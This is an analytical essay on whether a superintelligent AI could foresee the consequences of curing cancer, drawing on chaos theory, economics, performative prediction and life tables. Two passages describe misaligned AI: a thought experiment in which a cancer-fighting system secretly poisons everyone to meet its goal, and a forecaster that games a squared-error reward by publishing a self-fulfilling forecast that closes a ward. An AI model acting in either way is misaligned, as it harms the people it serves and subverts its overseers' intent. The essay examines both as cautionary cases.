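# Could a superintelligent AI foresee all the consequences of curing cancer?

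## The claim and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in virtually every field, though it is still limited by physical law and the data it can obtain. Heads of AI companies often promise that AI of this kind, or something approaching it, will cure cancer. Doctors and drug makers dispute when this will happen, and some dispute the whole idea. Less attention goes to whether the machine, if it did find a cure, could also work out everything the cure would go on to do to patients, hospitals, companies and public budgets. Some people think it could not, however intelligent it was. Their argument has no standard text. Parts of it appear in essays on the limits of AI, in disputes about medicine, and in forum threads such as *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong, so anyone who wants to test it must first put the parts in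 order.

### One cure and one hospital ward

Suppose that from 2030 a safe, cheap cure permanently ends cancer deaths in the United States, which Joel Thayer, a policy adviser writing in Townhall, currently puts at roughly 600,000 a year. A real cure would probably arrive piecemeal and work better on some tumours than on others, and people disagree about what "cure" means. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, points to the epidemiologists' "statistical cure", which means that five years on, people who had the disease are no likelier to die than people who never had it. This test case counts deaths and assumes that the medicine works, so that only the consequences are in doubt.

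The direct effect of a cure is what it does to a person who has, or would have had, cancer. Before 2030, a woman in a small town with bowel cancer would have had an operation and months of chemotherapy at the county hospital. With the cure, she takes a short course of a cheap drug and goes home. A downstream effect is anything that follows from the direct effect, or from the way people and institutions respond to it.

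The hospital sends no bill for the operation or the infusions. The physician Emilia Javorsky observed in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that American hospitals earn more when they deliver more care, whether or not the care works. A patient who needs little care therefore brings in little money, and after a few years the hospital's board closes the cancer ward. The cure has made life worse for a man with a blood disease unrelated to cancer, who used to have his transfusions on that ward and now drives two hours to the next town.

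Some of these links are stronger than others. The woman's recovery is true by assumption, and the lost income follows from the way insurers pay. The closure is less certain, because it and everything after it depend on decisions that people have yet to make. The board might give the ward to heart patients, some of them alive only because of the cure; the state might pay to keep it open; or a larger hospital company might buy the place. Whether the man has a long drive depends on which of these things happens and on where the next hospital is.

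### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. A cure for cancer changes many linked systems, among them households, hospitals, companies and public budgets.
2. Those systems respond, and their responses change one another.
3. No model covers every response.
4. Therefore no system, however intelligent, fully comprehends the result.

Few people would deny that a cure changes many systems or that those systems respond. The county hospital is a small example of both. The argument depends mostly on the premise that no model covers every response. This could mean that no model does so yet, which is true but doesn't support a conclusion about systems "however intelligent". It could also mean that no possible model could do so, which needs an argument.

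Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is optimistic about AI, but his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve. One limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Another is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially, so he thinks that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict "only marginally further ahead" than today's computers. Other writers add that a complete model of the world would have to include the modeller.

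Amodei argues that, given time, intelligence "routes around" many of these limits, for instance by building instruments that collect the missing data. Much of what a forecaster lacks about the county hospital is ordinary information that somebody could gather, such as its accounts, its staffing, and the distances its patients travel. Missing data is therefore a weak reason to think the forecaster's ignorance is permanent. Chaos would be a stronger reason if hospitals and budgets behave like chaotic systems, which the argument so far has only assumed.

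The usual definitions of very capable AI don't establish that it could foresee every consequence, either. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and running as millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, used a stronger definition: a system more intelligent and powerful than all of humanity's intelligence combined. Both definitions describe how well a system thinks, but a forecast also depends on how much the system has been able to observe.

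The step from the premise about models to the conclusion also depends heavily on the word "fully". The conclusion that no system fully comprehends the result follows only if comprehending a result means having a model of every response. In everyday use, "comprehend" means much less. A life insurer can estimate closely how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and few people would say that it doesn't understand its business.

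### Four levels of foresight

A person can foresee a consequence in more or less detail, and four levels are enough to pull the argument apart.

| Level | What the forecaster knows | The county hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | That this sort of effect will occur | Some patients without cancer will lose services that cancer treatment helped to pay for |
| Direction | Whether a quantity rises or falls | Those patients will, on average, travel further |
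| Size | How much, within a stated range | The average extra journey in 2035 lies between two given distances, with a given probability |
| Particular events | What happens, where and when | This hospital closes its ward in March 2033 |

Full comprehension means foresight at all four levels for every downstream effect. The claim that no system could have this is almost certainly true but nearly trivial, because a single missed event would prove it, and an event such as a board's vote may depend on which member was ill that evening. No system could foresee every effect of a new bus timetable either, or everything that would happen in a world where nobody cures cancer, such as which hospitals would close their wards in March 2033. On this reading, the claim has little to do with cures or superintelligence.

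It is also hard to find anyone who claims that all the consequences could be foreseen. Amodei opens his essay by granting that no one can know the future "with any certainty or precision", and he expects the effects of powerful AI to be even less predictable than those of earlier technologies. He offers his forecasts as educated guesses that may capture the flavour of what happens even if most details turn out wrong. He therefore claims some foresight about the kinds and directions of effects, but not about particular events.

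A more interesting claim, which could well be false, is that even a superintelligence could not foresee the *main* kinds of effect, their directions and their rough sizes. Whether it correctly predicts a particular board meeting would not settle this. Judging the claim requires evidence about how well real forecasts of this kind do and what makes them fail.

A forecaster doesn't have to reach the levels in order. The life insurer knows a size without knowing the particular events behind it. Direction can also be harder to predict than it looks. Amodei predicts that the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and the public health insurance for older people, will be "radically improved", because the ratio of working-age to retired people will change drastically. His forecast covers a package of medical advances that includes a doubled lifespan, not just a cure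 for cancer. Still, the direction depends on whether people who stay healthy go on working, which the medicine does not decide. The programmes gain if they do, but lose money if people retire at the usual age and draw benefits for longer.

The most serious failure is to miss a kind of effect altogether, since forecasters don't give a range for an effect they haven't listed. The word "main" is also a problem, because an effect that is minor for a country may be major for one person. The man with the long drive would hardly show up in a national account of the cure, so a forecaster who left him out could fairly claim to have caught the main effects.

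### Whether AI will find a cure at all

The claim about foresight is separate from the doubt that superintelligence will cure cancer in the first place. Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer* (2026) makes the fullest case for that doubt. Javorsky directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the institute summarises her position that biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives are bigger bottlenecks than raw intelligence.

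Her argument about data starts from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which enthusiasts cite as proof of what AI can do for biology. She told the Center for Humane Technology that AlphaFold worked because scientists worldwide had spent decades filling a public database with protein sequences and their structures. Cancer has no comparable database, and the United States does not even pool the genetic and imaging data that clinics nationwide already collect. Biology, unlike physics, also lacks basic laws from which a machine could calculate the rest. More than nine in ten treatments that work in mice fail in people. As for incentives, companies have dropped promising antibiotics because doctors must use new ones sparingly, so sales do not cover the cost of approval.

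She supports this with a historical comparison. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now doubles in 73 days, yet the number of new therapies approved has stayed flat. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because her opponents promise a growing ability to reason about findings, not just more findings. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, agrees with most of her essay but objects on nearly this point. He thinks she underrates how much depends on finding the right algorithm and how far away it is.

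Amodei had answered this sort of argument before Javorsky made it. He pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratories and invents new ways of measuring, and so produces new data rather than only analysing what exists. He also expects trials to go quickly when a drug works very well, as they did for the COVID vaccines. Javorsky replies that a trial for an infection shows results within days of exposure, while a cancer trial has to follow patients for five or six years, and that the vaccines came after more than a decade of work on the underlying technology. They disagree about whether intelligence can speed up the supply of evidence from living patients, though Amodei allows that a cancer cure may take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

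None of this bears directly on the foresight claim, because the test case assumes a cure exists. Even if Javorsky is entirely right about the laboratory, we could still ask whether a superintelligent AI could foresee the consequences of a cure that human scientists found. Her reasoning does apply in part, because if scarce measurements limit a very intelligent biologist, they may also limit a very intelligent forecaster of the effects on hospitals and pension funds.

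### The machine that cures cancer by killing people

The other claim to distinguish is an old warning about badly specified goals. The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?* repeats a version from Forbes, in which an AI system built to fight cancer concludes that the efficient course is to eliminate all biological life. jefftk's *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* gives a longer story. People assign a system the goal of reducing cancer incidence, and it offers a compound that prevents the disease very effectively. The whole world takes it. Years later, a molecular clock in the compound releases a toxin that kills everyone who carries a trace of it, before they can grow old enough to develop cancer.

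This machine has excellent foresight. It predicted that the poison would meet the goal only if nearly everybody took it, so it added the helpful drug. The fault lies in the goal, and in the people who could not foresee what the machine foresaw. Better foresight would make such a machine more dangerous, but it would help the well-meaning machine in the test case, which would not knowingly harm the man with the blood disease but may not know about him.

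### Who promises the cure

The best-known version of the promise dates from October 2024, when Amodei wrote that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that cuts of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible". He noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year, so ordinary science was already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. But a fall of 2% a year removes only about 64% of deaths in 50 years and 87% in 100, so reaching 95% would take more than speeding up the existing trend.

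Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was vaguer in September 2025. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post arguing for building data centres much faster, he wrote, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." By June 2026 members of the American cabinet were making the promise too, and Demsas found that its best-known advocates meant different things by it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools such as AlphaFold that speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalised vaccine for his dog. Amodei is counting on AI systems to build better ones until one can solve nearly anything.

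On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible, and that the founders' letter to the same investors used the softer phrase "potentially curing". That August, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (Kalinic), Amodei had written that saying AI will cure cancer is "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people find it deceptive. He was careful again on the day of the listing, when, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*, he said that AI working with people "could" compress a century of medical progress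 into a decade, and that clinical trials still take time. The boldest wording is in the video, which was made to help sell shares, and that is a reason to give it less weight than the essay.

These are promises about finding cures. Apart from Amodei's few lines on Social Security and Medicare, they include little about how the cures would affect everything else.

### Why foresight about a cure matters for larger risks

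A cancer cure is close to the best case for forecasting a large change. Nearly everyone wants it, and it would be a single change with a known starting date, in a country that keeps detailed records of deaths, hospital bills and public spending. If a forecaster still missed its main effects, there would be reason to worry about a period in which many changes of that size happened together, some of them unwelcome.

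*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns of such a "disorienting range of developments" and adds that people cannot always leave the resulting problems for future AI systems to solve. Amodei's list for 7 to 12 years of progress includes the end of most cancer, the end of most infectious disease and a doubling of the human lifespan. AI development is already speeding up. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

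Failing to foresee one consequence of a cure would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. If nobody predicted which hospital would close in March 2033, the mistake would endanger nobody outside that hospital's district. A failure could matter on a larger scale if forecasters missed a whole kind of harm, or if an effect was far larger than anyone's predicted range, and it arrived faster than institutions could correct it. Even successfully forecasting the effects of a cure would give little reassurance about the next change, because forecasters might not have the same records or advance warning.

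## Theoretical arguments that some consequences cannot be predicted

If no possible model could predict every response to a cure, some obstacle must exist that more intelligence, computing power and data could not remove. Physicists, economists and philosophers have proposed several. People discussing superintelligence mention chaos most often, and it is the easiest to quantify.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

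Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error δ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a larger size Δ. The error grows exponentially, so after a time t it is roughly δ multiplied by e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon, T:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

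The horizon is hard to push back because it grows only with the natural logarithm (ln) of the measurement's precision. Errors double every (ln 2)/λ. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds (ln 1,000)/λ to T. This is only about ten doubling times, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add about ten more.

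Heninger (2023) worked through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. A ball bounces between three round disks on a frictionless table. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart, and each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least five. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can then tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow about three bounces of useful prediction, and one a million times more accurate would add fewer than nine. Quantum physics prevents further improvement, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

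*Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which he wrote with Aysja Johnson, extends the argument to other chaotic systems. After about 10 days, detailed weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. Human brains may be even harder to predict. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the Lyapunov time (1/λ) of chaotic activity in neurons at typically less than a second. If a hospital board member's decision depended on such activity, even a physically perfect copy of their brain would soon stop matching the original.

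If hospitals and budgets behaved like this, nobody in 2030 could know that a particular ward would close in March 2033. AI Impacts thinks that markets probably involve some chaos, but accepts that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many interacting parts. Nobody appears to have shown that a health economy is chaotic in the sense of the formula, let alone measured its λ. Chaos requires small differences to keep growing, so a close vote decided by one board member's illness is not enough to show it. Hospitals can also absorb small disturbances, for example by drawing on reserves after an unexpectedly bad month and carrying on much as before.

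Even if the health economy were chaotic, the limit on foresight would depend on how fast errors grew. The churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be under 100,000 years, so the chaos would not limit forecasts on a human timescale. A thousandfold improvement in the data would extend a forecast of hospital finances by about 20 days if errors doubled every two days, but by about 20 years if they doubled every two years, which would be plenty for someone in 2030 who wants to know about 2035.

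Averages can stay predictable beyond the prediction horizon. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 40% chance of closing their cancer wards by 2035, and their boards decide independently, the number of closures will almost certainly fall between 350 and 450, even if no one can know which boards will vote to close. But if a new Medicare payment rule pushes all the boards the same way, the unpredictable differences between their decisions no longer cancel out, and the total could be well outside that range. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* also describes forms of chaos in which the averages themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. A cure would certainly shift the averages, but on a known date and for a known reason, so a forecaster could try to work out the shift.

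An agent can also control a chaotic system without predicting it. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the board. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the ball's unpredictability therefore doesn't establish a limit on how well someone can play. In the test case, a state government could promise everyone a transfusion service within half an hour's drive and pay whichever hospital was willing to run it. The man with the blood disease would then have a predictable journey, even if nobody could predict which hospital he would drive to. This kind of control has to be continuous, and AI Impacts notes that the corrections must come faster than the system's Lyapunov time. Some writers doubt that correction could keep up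 with the side effects of a powerful technology.

The argument from chaos may also overstate the limits on foresight. People live among the same chaotic systems and still run hospitals and pension funds for decades, so much must remain predictable. The dispute is about how much more a superintelligence could predict. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence gives less of an advantage as goals become more distant, because rules of thumb replace detailed prediction. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are hard to find too, and that chief executives may owe their jobs to other skills, such as charisma. It accepts that extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic system, but not that the benefit is negligible.

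### Computation without shortcuts

A forecaster who knew a system's exact starting state and rules would still have to work out what the rules imply, and for some systems there may be no quick way to do that. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. He often illustrates it with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines its colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its neighbours. Some rules produce plain stripes, which make the thousandth row easy to predict, but others produce patterns so intricate that the only known way to find that row is to compute the 999 before it.

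Wolfram thinks that nature is full of such systems. His "Principle of Computational Equivalence" is an unproven thesis that the computations in a complicated natural system are as sophisticated as any that a brain or an AI can perform. If so, no forecaster can count on working out what the system will do before the system does it.

Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts for predicting a cellular automaton. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, then gave it the start of new patterns to continue. It got the simple patterns right but the complicated ones only "vaguely right", and once a prediction had gone slightly wrong, the rest got steadily worse. The network was tiny by present standards, and a larger one might do better, though he saw little sign that more training would help. Wolfram acknowledges that an AI could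 get every cell right by running the automaton's rule, but this would take a great deal of computation.

Irreducibility therefore rules out shortcuts but not simulation. Hospitals change slowly compared with a computer, so a machine that had the rules and exact starting state of the American health system might simulate it faster than events unfold. It would have neither, but because of missing data and theory rather than irreducibility. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that can be predicted with limited effort. One is probably the number of Americans who will turn 70 in 2035, which a forecaster can estimate by counting the people who turn 65 in 2030, subtracting expected deaths and adjusting for migration. The sequence of hospital mergers over the same five years may have no such shortcut. Scientists build good approximate models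 from these pockets, but the features people care about most may not be among them.

### A model that contains its own forecaster

*Lenses of Control*, a LessWrong post about why people might be unable to control advanced AI, argues that modeling the results of introducing a new technology requires modeling the entire world, "including the agent running the model". The forecaster, which is only a small part of the world, would then have to contain a complete description of it.

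*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of what theorists don't yet understand about reasoning from inside an environment, explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives in the real world, which is bigger than she is, so she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. The standard theory of learning from evidence, in which a reasoner lists all the possible worlds and rules them out one by one, doesn't fit Emmy because the true world is too big to be on her list. One open problem in the survey is how an agent should combine several models at different levels of detail. People do this all the time, if not very rigorously. A hospital planner might use one model for next month's nursing rota and another for the national price of drugs.

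A computer program can contain a full copy of its own code, so the problem is that Emmy runs out of room for everything else, not self-reference itself. Other proofs that perfect prediction fails don't involve size. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed that, "in a limited sense", no device can predict the future unerringly, even in a universe without chaos or quantum uncertainty. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) traces results of this kind to the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who declared that all Cretans are liars.

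In a simplified version of the argument, somebody asks a machine, "Will your answer to this question be no?", and it must reply yes or no. If it replies yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no. If it replies no, it is wrong because its answer was no. According to *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, the general result holds however early the computer starts, and even if somebody tries to give it the correct answer along with the question. So every predictor gets at least one question wrong. This refutes literal omniscience, but it gives no reason to think that those questions include how curing cancer would affect hospital wards or pension costs.

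*Lenses of Control* concedes that simplified models can help, but argues that simplifying reduces accuracy and that in "a chaotic and interconnected world" the inaccuracies may compound. This argument against approximate models again depends on chaos, and on the chaos acting fast enough to matter. The post gives two historical examples. The plough led to dense populations, social classes and large-scale war, and jet planes have harmed society in ways their engineers did little to prevent. But according to the post, such designers did not try to think through the wider consequences, so the examples are weak evidence about what someone who tried could have foreseen.

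Having to predict its own behaviour could still make it harder in practice for a superintelligence to foresee the consequences of curing cancer. If hospital boards asked it whether to close their cancer wards, for example, it would have to predict its own future advice. It could make this easier by committing to a simple rule, such as advising closure only after three years of losses, because it would then need only a rough model of its own behaviour.

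### What people know and what they have yet to discover

Much of what a forecaster needs is known only by people who have never written it down. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, as an objection to central planning. He argued that an economy depends partly on countless facts about particular times and places that only the people on the spot know. National statistics leave these facts out. At a county hospital, for example, the head nurse may know that two colleagues will retire if the cancer ward shrinks, and a driver may know which patients would rather skip a transfusion than travel on a winter road.

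A superintelligence could ask the nurse and the driver, or work out some of what they know from staff records and phone data. But later economists in Hayek's tradition argued that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. A nurse in 2030 can't say whether she will accept a job 60 miles away in 2033, because she hasn't decided and may not know what her decision will depend on. Collecting every fact available in 2030 would not supply the answer. A forecaster could still estimate what share of nurses in her position would move.

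Hayek's essay also gives a reason for optimism about rough forecasts. He observed that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. The price conveys enough of the knowledge scattered among many people for everyone to adjust. Forecasters can use prices too. If investors sold their shares in hospital companies on the news of a cure, the fall in price would reveal something about what thousands of informed people expected, though not which wards would close.

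The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can scientifically predict what they will know only later. His claim about future knowledge is close to a point of logic, since anyone who could state in 2030 the full content of a discovery from 2036 would have made the discovery in 2030. Popper meant this claim to apply to calculating machines as well as to scientists.

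Later discoveries could easily change the consequences of a cure. Some of the people it saves will live long enough to develop dementia. If an effective dementia treatment arrives in 2036, far fewer of them will need nursing homes, and a forecast that ignored this possibility could be badly wrong about the cost of their care. But a forecaster can allow for a discovery without knowing its content. For example, they could give a dementia treatment a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and widen the range for nursing-home costs to match. Popper, who argued against prophecies about history as a whole, accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

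His argument also implies that a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries, which might be the most important ones in a world that contained such a machine. It could still foresee many discoveries that human scientists were about to make, because it might have made them already.

### When old patterns stop holding

In the 1970s, economists commonly predicted the effects of a new policy using equations fitted to past data. The economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that these equations described how people behaved while they expected the old policy to continue. A new policy changes what people expect, so it may also change the pattern that the equations describe. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

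A cure would be this kind of change. Suppose that before the cure, when a cancer ward's income fell by a tenth, its board closed it in one case out of 50 and otherwise kept it open because it expected the income to recover. After the cure, boards would know that the income won't recover, and the same fall might lead half of them to close their wards. A forecaster who relied on the old equation would miss nearly all of these closures, however many years of records it was based on.

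Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, makes a similar criticism of big data. He argues that patterns learned from the past are usually bad at predicting fundamental shifts. He mentions Google Flu Trends, which tried to track influenza through people's web searches. It predicted poorly, partly because advertisements influenced what people searched for and Google kept changing its search algorithms. Wolfram found the same weakness on a very small scale when he trained a neural network on part of a regular wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring. The network reproduced that part well but failed to continue the wave.

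Lucas's remedy was to model the choices behind the pattern, which here means what the boards want, expect and can afford. Helbing likewise thinks that an explanatory model with a little of the right data is often superior. A superintelligence that extrapolated from hospital records would be subject to the Lucas critique, while one that understood why boards keep loss-making wards open would have a much better chance of predicting their decisions. It would still have to guess how quickly boards come to believe that the cure is permanent, since they have no earlier cure for cancer to learn from.

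### Forecasts that change the outcome

People may also learn of a forecast and act on it in ways that change the outcome, which makes the forecast self-affecting. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the result (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

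Suppose a superintelligence publishes a probability, p, that the county hospital will close its cancer ward within a year. Nurses read the forecast and look for other jobs, and lenders raise their rates, so a higher forecast makes closure more likely. Suppose the true probability is then 0.2 + 0.5p. Publishing 0.2 would make the true probability 0.3, and publishing 0.8 would make it 0.6. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.2 + 0.5p, whose only solution is p = 0.4. A correct forecast is therefore still possible, but the superintelligence has to account for these reactions before it publishes.

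*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year. When the forecast is a probability, the proof can be drawn as a graph of the true probability against the published one, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. At a published probability of 0, the curve cannot be below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0. At a published probability of 1, it cannot be above the diagonal, because no probability is greater than 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

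If the response does jump, there may be no such point. For example, the state might pay for a rescue whenever the published probability of closure is 0.5 or more, and the rescue might cut the true probability from 0.7 to 0.1. If the machine publishes 0.7, the state steps in and the true probability falls to 0.1. If it publishes 0.1, the state does nothing and the true probability stays at 0.7. Any other number is also wrong, because the true probability is always 0.7 or 0.1. Many real programmes have thresholds like this. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

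*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can get around the jump by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose the machine makes forecasts for 900 hospitals that all face the same rescue rule. It picks 600 at random and publishes a closure probability of 0.499 for each, then publishes 0.5 for each of the other 300. The state rescues none of the 600, and about 420 of them close. It rescues all of the 300, and about 30 of them close. In total, about 450 of the 900 hospitals close, or half, as the forecasts implied. The forecasts pass any statistical test that doesn't distinguish between 0.499 and 0.5.

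These forecasts are also nearly useless, because every hospital received practically the same number, although some had a 70% chance of closing and others a 10% chance. Perdomo draws this conclusion himself and shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation between cases. The forecaster also has to publish forecasts and watch the results to learn how people respond. With the best known methods, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

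Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) began research on the machine-learning version of the problem in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They defined a model as "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. One way to look for a stable model is to publish its predictions, collect the new data, retrain and repeat. In the hospital example, a machine that starts at 0.2 and then repeatedly publishes the true probability produced by its last forecast moves to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. This works because the true probability changes by only half as much as the forecast. If every rise of 0.1 in the forecast lowered the true probability by 0.15, because officials overreacted to bad news, each revision would overshoot by more than the one before, even though a correct forecast existed.

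The general theorem has the same form. Let ε be how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β how strongly a shift in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, and that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any learning method whose total regret, meaning its extra error compared with the best single model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. All these results depend on repetition. A forecaster who publishes closure risks every month could learn how hospitals react, but could not learn the reaction to the cure's announcement this way because the announcement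 happens only once.

A stable forecast may also be useless or have bad effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes predicting accurately from predicting in order to influence events, as when a doctor predicts a disease to prevent it. A warning that a town is about to lose its transfusion service might do the most good if it led people to save the service and so turned out to be false. A superintelligence could avoid influencing events by keeping its forecast secret, but then nobody could use the forecast to save the service.

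Sometimes people respond to a forecast in a way that allows more than one forecast to come true. Suppose the machine publishes a 0.2 probability that the ward will close, and enough staff stay to make the probability 0.2. If it had published 0.98, so many would have left that the probability would have been 0.98. Either forecast would be correct if published, so the machine could not decide between them by learning more about the hospital. It would in effect be choosing what happens to the ward. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and distinguish it from learning, the ordinary way to become more accurate.

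A machine rewarded for accuracy could have a reason to choose a harmful forecast. If its trainers penalise it by the square of its error, a correct forecast that the ward will close with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.2 and about 0.02 for a forecast of 0.98. The machine would therefore score better by publishing 0.98 and emptying the ward. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proposes removing this incentive by having the machine treat people's response as fixed while it chooses its forecast, then update the response and choose again, until the two agree. The machine then has no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another, and the one it reaches depends on accidents such as where it started. If it started from a low number, the ward would probably stay open.

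## Population models of a world without cancer deaths

Since the early twentieth century, demographers have estimated how long people would live if one disease stopped killing them. Their models deal only with deaths, which rich countries record almost completely, and leave out hospitals and budgets. If any downstream effect of a cure is one of Wolfram's predictable "pockets", it is probably the change in the population's size and age distribution.

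### Taking cancer out of a life table

A life table takes the death rates of a single year and applies them to an imaginary group of 100,000 newborn babies. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) uses the American rates for 2024. In its table, 84,133 of the babies reach 65, 43,776 reach 85 and 2,116 reach 100. Adding up all the years the group lives and dividing by 100,000 gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years. Real babies won't have exactly these prospects, because death rates will change during their lives.

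To remove cancer, a demographer lowers the death rate at each age by cancer's share of the deaths and sends the 100,000 babies through the table again. The result is a cause-deleted life table. If S is the proportion of people who survive an age interval and r is cancer's share of the deaths in it, the standard formula is:

Survival without cancer = S^(1 − r)

Suppose that 90% of a group survive five years and that cancer causes 30% of the deaths. Without cancer, survival would be 0.90^0.7, or 0.929. Adding back the three people in every hundred who died of cancer would give 0.930. The formula gives slightly less because a few of those three would have died of something else within the five years.

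The formula follows from treating each cause of death as a separate risk. If people die at a constant rate m, the proportion still alive after time t is S = e^(−mt). Removing cancer lowers the rate to (1 − r)m, so the proportion alive becomes e^(−(1 − r)mt), which is S^(1 − r). The calculation assumes that cancer's share of deaths, r, stays the same throughout the interval. That share changes over a lifetime, so demographers apply the formula to short intervals and multiply the results.

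### Why the gain is only about three years

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *令和７(2025)年簡易生命表の概況*, the summary of Japan's official life tables for 2025, estimates that eliminating cancer deaths would add 3.07 years to life expectancy for men and 2.66 for women. About a quarter of Japanese men can expect to die of cancer, but the gain for men is much smaller than a quarter of their lifespan, which would be about 20 years.

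| Cause removed (Japan, 2025) | Men who would die of it | Years gained, men | Women who would die of it | Years gained, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 25.4% | 3.07 | 19.0% | 2.66 |
| Heart disease | 13.6% | 1.36 | 14.4% | 1.08 |
| Old age | 9.0% | 0.47 | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Cancer, heart disease and stroke together | 45.0% | 5.84 | 39.7% | 4.77 |

Someone saved from cancer eventually dies of something else, so a cure adds only the years between those two deaths. Dividing the gain in average life expectancy by the proportion of people who would have died of cancer gives about 12 extra years for each man saved and 14 for each woman. The gain is this small because cancer mostly kills old people. *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 38% of cancer deaths in Northern America, and 18% in Japan, occur between the ages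 of 30 and 69. Preventing just the deaths in that age range would add 1.26 years to life expectancy in Northern America.

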